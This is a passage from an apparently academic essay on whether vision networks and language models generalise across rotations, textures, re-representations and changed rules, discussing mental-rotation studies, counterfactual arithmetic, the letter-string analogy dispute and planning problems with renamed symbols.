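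Such generalisation can fail completely in the mental-rotation task, which is to decide whether two pictures show one object from different angles or an object and its mirror image. In *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments*, Khazoum, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) trained several Siamese networks on solid shapes made of ten cubes in a chain with three bends. In a Siamese network, two copies of one network each process a picture, and a classifier compares the results. Accuracy was close to 100% on the training shapes, even from new viewpoints, but fell to chance on new shapes. When the shapes turned only within the plane of the picture, the same network designs were accurate on new shapes too.

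Geometry may explain the difference. Rotating a picture in its plane moves every point by the same rule, whatever the picture shows. When an object rotates in depth, each point's movement depends on its distance from the viewer, which a flat picture does not directly give. Hidden surfaces also come into view. A network would have to work out the object's solid shape before it could apply a general rule. It can get the same training score more easily by memorising how each training object looks from different sides.

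Khazoum and colleagues built a different system that performs the rotation inside the network. Its encoder converts a picture into a three-dimensional grid of features. It learns this by encoding one view, turning the grid and reconstructing another view of the same object. A second module describes the chain as a sequence of directions, such as up, left and back, and a third compares the two descriptions. The system was 96% accurate on new shapes, roughly the same as the people in the study. Without the rotatable grid, the second module could not describe the shapes reliably.

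The comparison with the Siamese networks is not entirely fair, since they trained on 2,048 pairs of pictures and the new system's encoder alone used 50,000. Their failure may be partly due to a shortage of data. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* tests models trained on far more data. Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) took large vision transformers already trained on ordinary images and, without changing them, extracted the features from each layer for pairs of pictures. They then trained a small classifier on these features to distinguish rotated objects from mirrored ones.

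When only the horizontal angle changed, all four main families of models had some layer whose features allowed the classifier to beat chance. With unrestricted rotation, only the largest version of DINOv3 tested had any success, and only around its eighteenth layer. Meta trained DINOv3 without labels on about 1.7 billion images. In the layers that worked best on the easier task, the features of an object turning through a full circle also traced out a circle, a form of equivariance that nobody had built into the models.

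Google's vision transformer, which was trained on labelled categories, did worse than models trained without such labels. Mason and colleagues suggest that training on labels encourages a network to discard the pose, because an object has the same label from every angle. Discarding the pose helps a network name an object but prevents it from telling a rotated object from a mirrored one. This may also be why the middle layers of most models did better than the last ones.

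These results are weaker evidence about new objects than the test on new cube chains. Mason and colleagues generated 20,000 pairs for each task and held some out. Their shapes had only five to nine cubes, so many shapes in the held-out pairs had presumably also appeared in the classifier's training pairs. "Solve" in the title also means that a classifier trained on thousands of examples could find the answer in the vision models' features, not that the models gave the answer themselves.

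### Rotated letters and sketches

Vision-language models take pictures as input and answer in words, so they can be tested without an added classifier. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) showed six of these models pairs of pictures and asked, "If I rotate the first image, can I get the second image?" The table gives the percentage of genuine rotations that the two strongest models accepted.

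| Pictures | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Sketches of the same kinds of object | 84.8 | 73.2 |
| English letters in Times New Roman | 53.4 | 78.6 |
| Handwritten English letters | 39.1 | 37.0 |
| Handwritten characters from fifty scripts | 70.2 | 55.1 |

The photographs and sketches were rotated by multiples of 90 degrees and the characters by 10 to 90 degrees, so the upper and lower rows are not strictly comparable. Four smaller open models did much worse and answered "No" to most pairs. One of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, accepted 0.5 per cent of the rotated photographs, although it named every object in them correctly.

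Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on recognising what a picture shows instead of comparing shapes, so they fail when there is little to recognise. The drop from photographs to sketches fits this explanation, but the results for letters fit it less well. GPT-5.2 accepted more genuine rotations, and more false ones, across fifty scripts, many of them rare, than in Times New Roman. Its overall accuracy was about the same on both, at 75.6% and 74.3%. Gemini was less accurate on handwritten English than on the fifty scripts. Familiarity mattered more when the characters changed only in size. All six models then scored above 95% on English letters and between 74% and 83% on the fifty scripts.

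Some of the failure also seems to come from how the question is asked. When Qiu and colleagues put two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5.2 accepted 85% of genuine rotations in Malayalam script, up from 34%, while its correct rejections fell only from 94% to 91%. A model that could not compare the shapes could not have raised its combined accuracy on the two kinds of pair by so much. Qwen3-VL-30B, by contrast, mostly switched from answering "No" to answering "Yes" after it received a picture of other characters in four orientations. Its acceptance of genuine rotations rose from 2% to 87%, but its correct rejections fell from 100% to 23%.

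Qiu and colleagues also suggest that a model's visual encoder, which converts the picture into features, may keep the necessary information and the language part may lose it. Their evidence is that in one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a character's features stayed fairly similar when the character turned. They measured the similarity of two lists of features $u$ and $v$ by the cosine,

$$\frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

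which equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction. But an encoder that gave every character the same features would score a perfect 1 and contain no information about which character it was. The useful comparison is whether a character's features are closer to those of its own rotated copy than to those of other characters.

The classifier that Mason and colleagues used is a better test of what an encoder retains. One of their tasks used rotated and mirrored strings in an artificial script, and the early layers of all four main model families contained enough information to tell them apart. A vision-language model could therefore plausibly have the relevant features and fail to use them. Whether this happens in Qwen2.5-VL-7B is unknown.

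### Shortcuts, texture and noise

Changes of appearance, such as a new texture or added noise, alter an object's pixels but not its position. They are difficult for a network mainly because it may have learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. Texture is a real example of a shortcut, unlike the invented red pixel in the cats-and-dogs example. Nearly every photograph of an elephant shows wrinkled grey skin, so a network that relies on the skin will do well on held-out photographs of elephants.

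*Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018) tested this with forty silhouettes, each filled with the surface of a different object. The widely used convolutional network VGG-19 ranked the shape's label first for only five of them, and 209th on average across all forty. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019) describes a similar experiment with hundreds of pictures, including a cat with elephant skin and a bear made of aluminium cans. People nearly always named the shape, while four image classifiers tended to name the texture.

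An earlier study, *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016), had reported nearly the opposite, that networks became sensitive to fine differences in shape simply by training on photographs. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (2023) offers a way to reconcile the findings by distinguishing local features of a contour, such as the curve of an ear, from the overall arrangement of the parts. Networks clearly use the local features but seem to have no access to the overall arrangement. This would let them identify some silhouettes without recognising the whole shape as people do.

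Learned invariance to noise can also be narrow. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on distorted pictures could outperform people on those distortions, but generalised very poorly to others. Training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did not make a network robust to uniform noise, which alters brightness by random amounts, although people find the two much alike. In the augmentation formula, $p$ never produced uniform noise, so nothing in the training taught the network to treat the two kinds alike.

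Nautilus' *Same or Different?* describes work from 2021 by Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers, who trained four convolutional networks to decide whether two outlined shapes were identical. Thickening the outlines from one pixel to two often reduced accuracy from almost perfect to barely above chance. Puebla took this as evidence that such networks are very unlikely to learn the same-different relation by themselves. Christina Funke, who had worked on the same task, agreed that these networks had not learned it in a general way, but warned against concluding that no convolutional network could.

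### Whole shapes and broken outlines

Those experiments used older networks, but newer ones still have trouble with shape. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) reports testing five leading networks on pictures that combined one object's outline with another's texture. When the pictures had no shading to indicate depth, the networks labelled them by shape in 35% of trials and by texture in 27%. Unlike the classifiers in the 2019 article, they somewhat favoured shape, although the pictures were different.

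People named the shape correctly in 87% of trials and the texture in 56%. The researchers told people which of the two to name but gave the networks no such instruction, so it is hard to compare people's and networks' preferences for shape or texture. This difference does not explain the gap in shape recognition, however, because people's accuracy on shape alone was higher than the networks' combined accuracy on shape and texture.

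In a larger study, published in *iScience* in September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs. They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories, according to the German news agency dpa's report *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*. Some pictures became black silhouettes. Others kept only a texture, such as fur, with no outline, or filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which preserved its details but not its overall shape. The networks did consistently worse than people when recognition depended on the silhouette alone.

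In another experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named the animal or object easily, but most networks failed, labelling cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window screens or chain mail. These labels are reasonable descriptions of the filling, so the experiment partly measures whether a network names the shape or the filling. The plain silhouettes are better evidence of a problem with shape, since they have no competing pattern inside.

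ABC Color's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos para reconocer* (2026) quotes He as saying that no model fully reproduced the human pattern of recognition. A model could match people in most conditions and still fail to meet this standard. Models trained on pictures together with text were considerably closer to people overall than ordinary image networks. But according to dpa, they lost this advantage when the overall shape was missing or was the only clue.

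Broken outlines also make many networks less accurate. In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) tested 50 people and 1,038 networks on fragmented drawings of everyday objects, such as bananas and shovels. According to an earlier news report, apparently about the same experiment, Ferra.ru's *Учёные объяснили, почему человек лучше ИИ распознаёт объекты по фрагментам*, people remained accurate even on drawings that kept only 35% of the outline. Many networks' accuracy fell to chance level. The networks that approached human accuracy had been trained on huge collections of images and then on the task itself.

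This suggests that the weakness comes at least partly from training. Doshi (2025) supports this with a study of contour integration, the ability to join separate, aligned edges into one line. Standard convolutional networks trained to recognise objects did not do this, but they could learn to with further training. So if an off-the-shelf network fails, that does not show that its design rules the ability out.

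### Robust, or only familiar?

Many researchers responded to these weaknesses by training on far more varied data. The best-known result is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures from the web and their captions. It has one encoder for pictures and one for text, trained so that each picture's features are close to those of its own caption and far from those of other captions. CLIP did very well on sketches, cartoons and other tests that researchers had designed to be out-of-distribution for models trained on ImageNet.

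CLIP may have succeeded because varied training produced features that work on unfamiliar kinds of picture, or because the web already contained so many sketches and cartoons that these tests were no longer out-of-distribution for it. *LAION-C* raised the same doubt about tests that use pictures with blur and noise. Both explanations predict high accuracy on sketches, so the scores alone are not evidence for one over the other.

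In 2023 Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested whether CLIP does well because its training data contains close matches to the test pictures. They removed pictures from a web dataset until the rest were no more similar to the test pictures than ImageNet was, then trained CLIP on what remained. Accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so close matches could not explain most of CLIP's success.

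In 2024 many of the same researchers cut the training data more drastically for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They separated natural photographs from renditions, such as drawings and paintings, and trained CLIP on datasets that left out one of these styles. A significant part of its performance on a style depended on having examples of that style in training. They concluded that models trained on web-scale data only appear to generalise to new domains.

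These results are compatible because the two experiments removed different things. After the 2023 cut, the dataset could still contain many drawings that did not closely resemble a test picture. A model can learn from drawings of horses and boats how drawings tend to differ from photographs, which helps it recognise a drawing of a teapot. When all the drawings are removed, it has to generalise from photographs to drawings without any examples of how they differ. Madan and colleagues found something similar for viewpoints, where examples of other combinations helped networks with the missing ones. Broad data therefore produces some real generalisation, mainly to new combinations of familiar kinds of object and familiar styles. "Illusion" is too strong a word for that, although it is fair for the claim that CLIP handles styles it has never trained on.

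Training data and objectives also seem to matter more than architecture for changes of pose. Al-Tahan, Shayanfar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to object rotation in humans and deep neural networks*, tested people and networks on images of 176 objects rotated in depth. Both were less accurate at unusual angles, such as views from above or below, but the networks lost more accuracy. Differences in training objective accounted for roughly 20% of the variation between models and the number of training images for roughly 15%, while the choice between a convolutional network and a transformer mattered little. These are correlations among existing models, and models with larger training sets often have different objectives too, so the percentages do not measure the effect of changing either.

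Claim A, that models generalise under symmetry transformations that designers built in or training data displayed, therefore overstates learned invariance unless "displayed" is read strictly. A few rotated objects in the training set are not enough. For rotations in depth, the data must show the change on many kinds of object, and even then models generalise inconsistently to unfamiliar solid shapes. Rotations in the plane transfer to new objects more easily, though a vision-language model may still answer questions about them badly. But claim A understates what networks can do if it means that they can never go beyond the transformations in their training data. Dinh and Deny's network recognised digits at angles left out of its training because it had learned a step that it could repeat.

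## When two presentations pose the same task

According to Claim B, models fail when someone puts a task into a new form that people treat as the same task. To test this, an experimenter must first be sure that the two forms pose the same task. A rotated scan raises little doubt, because it contains the same pixels as the original in different places. But two presentations of a problem can have nothing visible in common, and then the experimenter needs an argument to show that they pose the same task.

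### Number scrabble

In the game of number scrabble, two players take turns choosing digits from 1 to 9, without repeats. The first to hold three digits that sum to 15 wins. Suppose Ann opens with 9, Bob takes 8 and Ann takes 2. Bob must take 4 to block 9 + 2 + 4. He then holds 8 and 4, so Ann must take 3. Bob takes 6, which gives him two ways to win, with 1 (8 + 6 + 1) or with 5 (4 + 6 + 5). Ann can block only one of them.

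Following this takes some arithmetic, but the players can avoid it by writing the digits in a square:

$$\begin{matrix} 2 & 7 & 6 \\ 9 & 5 & 1 \\ 4 & 3 & 8 \end{matrix}$$

Every row, column and diagonal sums to 15. There are eight of these lines and exactly eight ways to pick three different digits that sum to 15, so every winning three is a line. Choosing a digit is therefore equivalent to marking its cell, and number scrabble is the same game as noughts and crosses. A player who holds 2 and 5 threatens to complete a diagonal with 8. Bob's 4, 6 and 8 are in three corners, and two of the lines between them are still open, which is a standard trap in noughts and crosses.

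Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, used this game as an example in *The Sciences of the Artificial*. According to the web page *Transparent representation*, he was discussing the extreme view that solving a problem just means representing it so that the solution is obvious. If this view is even partly true, presenting a problem differently can make it much easier or harder without changing its answer.

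### What has to match

Two problems are isomorphic when their states, moves and goals match one to one. A state of noughts and crosses is an arrangement of marks, together with whose turn it is. A state of number scrabble is the two players' digits and whose turn it is. Let $\varphi$ be the rule that replaces each digit by its cell in the square. It takes the start of one game to the start of the other, and for any states $s$ and $t$,

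$$s \to t \iff \varphi(s) \to \varphi(t), \qquad s \text{ is a win} \iff \varphi(s) \text{ is a win},$$

where the arrow stands for a legal move. The right answers then match too. If $f(s)$ is the set of best moves in number scrabble and $f'$ does the same job for noughts and crosses, then

$$f'(\varphi(s)) = \varphi(f(s)).$$

A good player of noughts and crosses who has the magic square can win at number scrabble by translating the position into noughts and crosses, choosing a cell, and translating that cell back into a number. For tasks without moves, such as doing a sum or reading a scan, two presentations pose the same task if their questions and answers match.

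This definition is too broad on its own. Someone could match every scan that shows a tumour with an odd number and every other scan with an even number, then claim that reading scans is the same task as telling odd numbers from even ones. The answers would match, but only because a radiologist had already read the scans. A re-representation therefore needs a translation that a person could carry out without knowing the answers. The square meets this requirement, since anyone can look up the cell for 7 without knowing who is winning.

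### Kind or degree?

A designer can build quarter-turns and other symmetry transformations into a network because they come from a known family. The rules of number scrabble do not include a grid, so a solver who would benefit from one has to find the mapping from digits to cells. Of the 362,880 ways to match nine digits with nine cells, only eight turn winning threes into lines, namely the square above and its rotations and reflections.

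The digits can be placed in the grid without trying every arrangement. The digit 5 belongs to four winning sets of three, each even digit to three, and each of the other odd digits to two. In noughts and crosses, the centre lies on four lines, each corner on three, and each remaining cell on two. So 5 must go in the centre and the even digits in the corners. This reasoning only helps someone who already suspects that there is a grid to fill.

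The line between the two kinds of change is less sharp than the example suggests, because rotating the board is itself an isomorphism, from the game to itself. Renaming blurs it further. Suppose the rules come with an explicit list of the winning threes, and someone replaces the digits throughout, in the list as well as in the position, by other digits. Any such renaming $\pi$ is a permutation, the permutations form a group, and the best moves change in a known way:

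$$f(\pi x) = \pi f(x).$$

A model is equivariant to renaming if consistently renaming things in its input renames them the same way in its output. By the definitions used so far, a consistent renaming is both a symmetry transformation and a re-representation, and it differs from a quarter-turn only in the size of the family of transformations it belongs to. Designers could build this equivariance into a model or train the model on randomly renamed copies of its data, but either would severely limit its use of ordinary language. A model that treated every noun as an interchangeable label could not use the fact that dogs bark unless the prompt included it, much as the network that ignored every rearrangement of four pixels could only count the white ones.

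Renaming does not cover number scrabble as people play it, though, because a fact about sums replaces the list of lines. No permutation of symbols turns "three in a line" into "sums to 15", and a solver needs some arithmetic to see that the two phrases pick out the same threes. So the difference is one of degree for renaming, but beyond renaming it seems fair to call it a difference in kind, since nobody can list every possible restatement of a task.

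Psychologists use a similar word, "rerepresentation", for something the solver does. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) uses it to mean changing one's own description of two systems until they match better. Someone who compares the solar system with an atom may group the eight planets together, or turn "the planet is smaller than the sun" into "the sun is larger than the planet". An experimenter's re-representation changes what is on the page, and the solver may have to re-represent the task mentally in response.

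### Who decides what is the same?

Under the formal definition, number scrabble and noughts and crosses are the same task, but a person who knows both games may never notice that they are. Psychologists have found that people can do much worse on one of two isomorphic problems than on the other. People also sometimes call things the same when no complete matching between them exists.

In research on analogy, two stories can count as a match even when they correspond only loosely. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) reprints an example in which a mule sees some pears on a window sill, suspects that they are rotten and wants to get some to find out. It can't reach them and is disappointed. In a second story, a girl thinks some records look bad and wants to buy them to check, but she can't afford them and is disappointed. In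 a third, the girl wants the records, can't afford them, and then decides that they are probably boring. The second story is the intended match because its events cause one another in the same way as those in the first. The mule also falls asleep and dreams of mountains of pears, but nothing in the second story corresponds to this.

The best-known account of such judgements is Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory, which separates the attributes of things from the relations between them. A mule is not much like a girl, but each wants to test a suspicion and cannot. Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, write one of the theory's requirements as

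$$\text{Map}(R(x_1,x_2)) = R'(y_1,y_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{Map}(x_1)=y_1 \wedge \text{Map}(x_2)=y_2.$$

If a relation in one system corresponds to a relation in the other, the things they relate must correspond too. If "sums to 15" corresponds to "lies in a line", then 2, 5 and 8 must correspond to the cells on one particular line. Each thing must also have at most one partner. Together these requirements come close to isomorphism.

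Human analogies do not have to meet that standard. Petersen and colleagues report that Keith Holyoak and Paul Thagard treated one-to-one matching as a pressure on the reasoner that similarity of meaning and the reasoner's purpose can outweigh. Similarity between two systems is also a matter of degree and depends on context. A teacher explaining how to carry may treat addition in base 9 and base 10 as one lesson, but a shopkeeper who confused the two would give the wrong change.

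A test of Claim B has to satisfy both standards. The experimenter needs a mapping between the two presentations to settle which answers are right, and evidence that people treat the presentations as the same, because the claim is about those cases. Number scrabble meets the formal standard, but it is doubtful whether it meets the human one for players who have never seen the square.

### From new notation to new rules

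Experimenters have changed presentations in many ways. The table arranges these changes by what the solver has to supply. It uses noughts and crosses as the example, starting from a written description that labels the cells a1 to c3.

| Change | Example | What the solver has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| New notation | Cells written as pairs of numbers, such as (1, 3) | A convention, which may already be familiar |
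| New names | Nine arbitrary words for the cells, with a list of the winning threes | The key, which is in the problem itself |
| New medium | A photograph of the board | A way of extracting the position before any reasoning starts |
| Changed rules | Three in a line loses | A new solution, because the old best moves may now be bad |

The first three changes preserve the states, the moves and the goals. The last, in which three in a line loses, keeps the positions and moves but reverses the goal, so a player who translated each position into ordinary noughts and crosses and played the best move there would soon choose bad moves. The changes are not ordered by difficulty. Many people would probably find number scrabble, which combines new names with a new notation for the lines, harder than the losing version.

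Addition in base 9 is a less obvious case. Base 9 has no digit above 8, and a 1 in the second column stands for nine. To add 27 and 62, take 7 and 2, which make nine, so write 0 and carry 1. Then 2, 6 and the carried 1 make nine again, so write 0 and carry 1:

$$27_9 + 62_9 = 100_9.$$

The answer to 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 and 100 in base 9. The procedure is the same in both bases, except that it carries at ten in base 10 and at nine in base 9. Renaming the digits cannot remove this difference, because base 10 has ten digits and base 9 has nine.

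Whether base 9 changes the task or only its presentation depends on how the task is defined. In base 9, 27 is the number twenty-five and 62 is fifty-six, so the sum above is 25 + 56 = 81 in another notation. The base is part of the presentation if the task is to add twenty-five to fifty-six, but it is one of the rules if the task is to answer the written question "27 + 62". A solver who goes through base 10 also has to convert two numbers in and one number out, which is more work than the addition. This makes changed rules a boundary case, close enough to the old task for people to expect some transfer but different enough for a failure to have other explanations.

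### Counterfactual tasks

The best-known study of changed rules is *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023). It treats a task as a function $f_w$ from questions to answers, where $w$ is the set of background conditions, such as the number base. The default conditions are those that most texts assume. A counterfactual task keeps the general procedure and changes $w$. A model that had learned the general procedure should do about equally well on both versions if they are equally hard, while a model that had learned something specific to the default should do worse on the counterfactual version.

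A model might also fail because it has not understood the new conditions. To test this, Wu and colleagues added an easier question to each task. For arithmetic, they asked which number comes next in the given base. The table shows GPT-4's percentage accuracy at adding two-digit numbers.

| Base | No request for steps | Asked to think step by step | After 16 worked examples | Easier question: next number |
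|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 99.9 | 98.0 |
| 9 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 88.4 | 90.0 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 11 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 86.9 | 91.0 |
| 16 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 88.7 | 100.0 |

GPT-4 could usually give the number that follows another in base 9, but it got most of the sums wrong. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, although these are closer to 10. Wu and colleagues interpret this as an effect of familiarity, similar to memorisation. The results for longer sums also fit this interpretation. When the numbers grew from two digits to four, accuracy fell from 98% to 83% in base 10 and from 39% to 15% in base 9.

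Sixteen worked examples raised accuracy in base 9 from 39% to 88%. This result deserves more attention than the headline, because a model that had only memorised base-10 sums could hardly have gained so much. Wu and colleagues rightly stress that the gap did not close and that the gains were levelling off. They also found that models which did better on a default task tended to do better on its counterfactual version, and concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

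GPT-4's accuracy fell on the other tasks too. When asked for the output of short programs, it was right 74% of the time in ordinary Python and 25% of the time in an invented version that counts the items in a list from one instead of zero. When asked whether a chess opening was legal, its accuracy fell from 88% to 54% after the knights and bishops swapped starting positions, where guessing would give 50%.

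Some of the eleven tasks were not changes of rule in the sense used here. In one, GPT-4 had to work out the coordinates of three objects in a room from directions such as "north" and "east". With ordinary directions and step-by-step answers, it placed all three correctly in 98% of cases. When the prompt turned the compass by 90 degrees, this fell to 24%, and when it turned the compass by 180 degrees, to 9%. Yet GPT-4 always gave the new directions correctly when asked only for those. A language model has no built-in equivariance to rotations of coordinates written as text, so the guarantee for equivariant image networks did not apply.

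Wu and colleagues separate changes that affect how the task works, such as the number base, from superficial ones that a model can undo. In a logical deduction task, they rewrote the premises to contradict common sense, for instance by replacing "dogs" with "headphones". A model could turn the headphones back into dogs and draw the conclusion without reasoning about headphones. GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 99% to 83%, and the researchers suggest that this shortcut may explain the relatively good result. But it cannot fully explain which tasks GPT-4 did worse on, because GPT-4 could have undone the turned compass in a similar way and evidently did not.

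### The letter-string dispute

Whether language models can reason by analogy became a public argument in 2022, when Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu published *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. One of their tests used letter-string puzzles, which Douglas Hofstadter had proposed for studying analogy. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter moved one step along the alphabet. Given no worked examples, GPT-3 outperformed the average of 57 students on most types of problem, and the researchers concluded that the ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model.

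Damian Hodel and Jevin West objected in *Response* (2023) that GPT-3 might be repeating patterns from its training data. They shuffled the alphabet and made some of the steps two letters long instead of one. They argued that if GPT-3 had a general ability, its accuracy should not depend on the alphabet, but its accuracy dropped. They also tested people, but only to confirm that the new problems were valid, since they did not think a comparison with people could settle whether GPT-3 reasons by analogy.

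Lewis and Mitchell ran the fullest version of the test. They made some alphabets by rearranging 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters and others from symbols. Each prompt included the whole alphabet. In one example, b and u have swapped places, so a u c d changes to a u c e just as a b c d changes to a b c e. They gave such problems to 263 people and three GPT models. The table shows average percentage accuracy across all the alphabets. In the harder problems, the second string differs from the first in a further way, such as running backwards or doubling each letter.

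| | Simplest problems | One further difference | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.4 | 35.8 | 31.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3 | 48.8 | 33.3 | 19.4 | 16.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0 | 17.5 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4 | 45.2 | 27.1 | 21.9 | 19.5 |

On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabet became stranger, and worst of all with symbols. This is the comparison that Claim B calls for. The same pattern appeared, less strongly, in problems with one or two further differences, except that with one, people's accuracy also dropped substantially when symbols replaced the letters. With three, both people and models did badly whatever the alphabet. (GPT-3 was no longer available for the symbol problems in the second column, so its figure there looks better than it should.)

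Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, had already replied to Hodel and West and to an earlier study by Lewis and Mitchell. They argued that a shuffled alphabet requires the solver to work out each letter's position in a list. Language models were known to be bad at counting, so they might have understood the analogy but miscounted. To test this, Webb and colleagues gave the problems to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs. Without being told to, it typically wrote code to look up the letters' positions, then identified the rule from these and applied it to the second string.

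GPT-4 performed about as well as people when it could use code, and significantly worse when it couldn't. Even with code, it got 50 of 120 problems wrong, but in 23 of those it had followed a different rule that also fitted the example. This is always possible with letter strings. If a b c changes to a b d, then l m n may change to l m o, but a solver can also take the rule to be "replace the last letter with d" and answer l m d. Lewis and Mitchell acknowledge that such problems have no single correct answer, and they scored the answers by the intuitions of the researchers they were criticising.

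The comparison does not show that counting was the whole obstacle, because the two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than the ability to run code. The prompt told the version without code to give only the answer. The version with code had no such instruction and typically wrote out its reasoning at length, which could account for some of the improvement. In problems where a sequence had to grow by a step of two letters, the model got nine out of ten wrong, usually because it assumed a step of one and ran no code to check. Webb and colleagues count this as further evidence of trouble with counting, but the model could equally have failed to notice that it needed to count.

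Lewis and Mitchell's checks also pose some difficulty for the counting explanation. When asked only which letter came next in a shuffled alphabet, the models were generally quite accurate. In the simplest problems, a solver can find the next letter by looking at the list, without numbering anything. Perhaps the models could do one such lookup but lost track when a problem needed several. That would be a weakness in carrying out the procedure, and it would leave open whether they had grasped the analogy.

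A second test from the same dispute points to a different problem. A digit matrix is a three-by-three grid of numbers that follows some rule, such as having the same digit throughout each row, and the solver has to fill in a missing entry. Lewis and Mitchell replaced the digits with symbols, leaving out the problems in which the order of the digits mattered. They also moved the blank, which had always been at the bottom right, to a random place.

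| | Original | Symbols for digits | Blank moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5 | 70.4 | 77.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 48.0 |
| GPT-4 | 81.0 | 79.2 | 47.7 |

Here new names made almost no difference. Moving the blank didn't lower people's scores, but it lowered GPT-4's by more than 30 points, even though GPT-4 located the blank every time in a separate check. A plausible reason is that a language model can fill the blank by continuing the text only when the blank is at the end. People see the whole grid at once, which would explain why the change looks trivial to them. Answer order also affected GPT-4's performance. In Webb and colleagues' own data on 18 sets of stories like the one about the mule, GPT-4 chose the right story 16 times when that story came first and 11 times when it came second.

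### Why a changed rule is weaker evidence

Adding in base 10 and adding in base 9 are different tasks, so a model can succeed at one and fail at the other without being inconsistent. But a model that solves a problem and then fails on a consistently renamed copy has given different answers to the same question, and only the change in presentation can explain the failure. Claim B is about cases of this second kind.

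Changing a task's rules also changes its difficulty in ways that are hard to remove. Wu and colleagues point out that base 11 has an additional digit and that sums in base 9 are longer on average, and they doubt that an objective measure of difficulty exists. Another of their tasks was to name a particular note of a famous tune in an unusual key. Musicians often recall the note in the usual key and then shift it, so for them the unusual key adds a step. Wu and colleagues reply that needing the extra step may itself be a sign of having learned the tune too specifically, but if so, most musicians have also learned it too specifically.

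Wu and colleagues also did not test people for comparison. They suggest that people might do worse under unfamiliar conditions too when short of time, but could adapt if they had long enough to think and revise. This distinguishes competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do under particular conditions. It is a reasonable guess about people, and the effect of sixteen worked examples in base 9 suggests that GPT-4's scores may also somewhat understate its competence.

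Shuffled alphabets fall in between. Researchers on both sides called them counterfactual tasks, which treats the order of the letters as a rule that the shuffle changes. But one can equally say that the order stays fixed and the letters swap names, so that u is now the name of the second letter. Each problem is then isomorphic to an ordinary one, and the printed alphabet is the key for translating between them. The two descriptions are equivalent. The shuffled version is harder because both people and models know the ordinary alphabet by heart but have to look up the new one. Renaming the letters adds this work without changing the problem's structure. When Webb and colleagues compared two shuffled alphabets, both of which GPT-4 had to look up, its accuracy with code was nearly the same on each.

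All of these experiments also used models from before reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps, became common. Lewis and Mitchell left reasoning models for later work, and Donvito and Lieto wrote in 2026 that no published work had systematically assessed systems as recent as GPT-5.2 on analogies and metaphors. The older results give some reason to expect an improvement, since GPT-4 did better in base 9 when asked for steps, and better on shuffled alphabets when it could reason at length and run code. But asking for steps made it worse in base 8, so the size of any improvement has to be measured. The fairest test for Claim B would rename only things whose original names didn't help solve the task, and would state every relation the solver needs in both versions.

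## Renamed symbols and rewritten problems

Results from letter-string puzzles with shuffled alphabets can be disputed, partly because the puzzles have no single correct answer. Planning problems are a cleaner test of Claim B, that models fail when a task is rewritten in a form that people treat as the same task. Each problem states all the rules the solver needs, so an experimenter can replace every name in it and still prove that the same solutions work. A program can also check any proposed solution step by step.

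### Planning with random names

A planning task has objects, facts that hold at the start, a goal, and actions that change the facts. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the solver can use it, and effects, which hold afterwards. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2026) gives the example of a truck in Paris and a package that has to reach London. The plan is to load the package, drive to London and unload it.

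Obfuscation replaces each of these meaningful names with the same arbitrary one wherever it appears. The table shows its effect on the drive to London, with names invented for illustration.

| | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Action | drive(truck, Paris, London) | gq7(k2, m9, w4) |
| Preconditions | at(truck, Paris), connected(Paris, London) | zb(k2, m9), rf(m9, w4) |
| Becomes true | at(truck, London) | zb(k2, w4) |
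| Stops being true | at(truck, Paris) | zb(k2, m9) |

A reader can guess what an action called "drive" does without looking at the rule that defines it. If random names replace the ordinary ones, the reader has to rely on the rule, which still fully specifies what the action does. Swapping the names in a plan for one version gives a plan for the other. Conventional planning programs only check whether two names are identical and don't use their meanings, so they are equivariant to renaming and solve exactly the same tasks in both versions.

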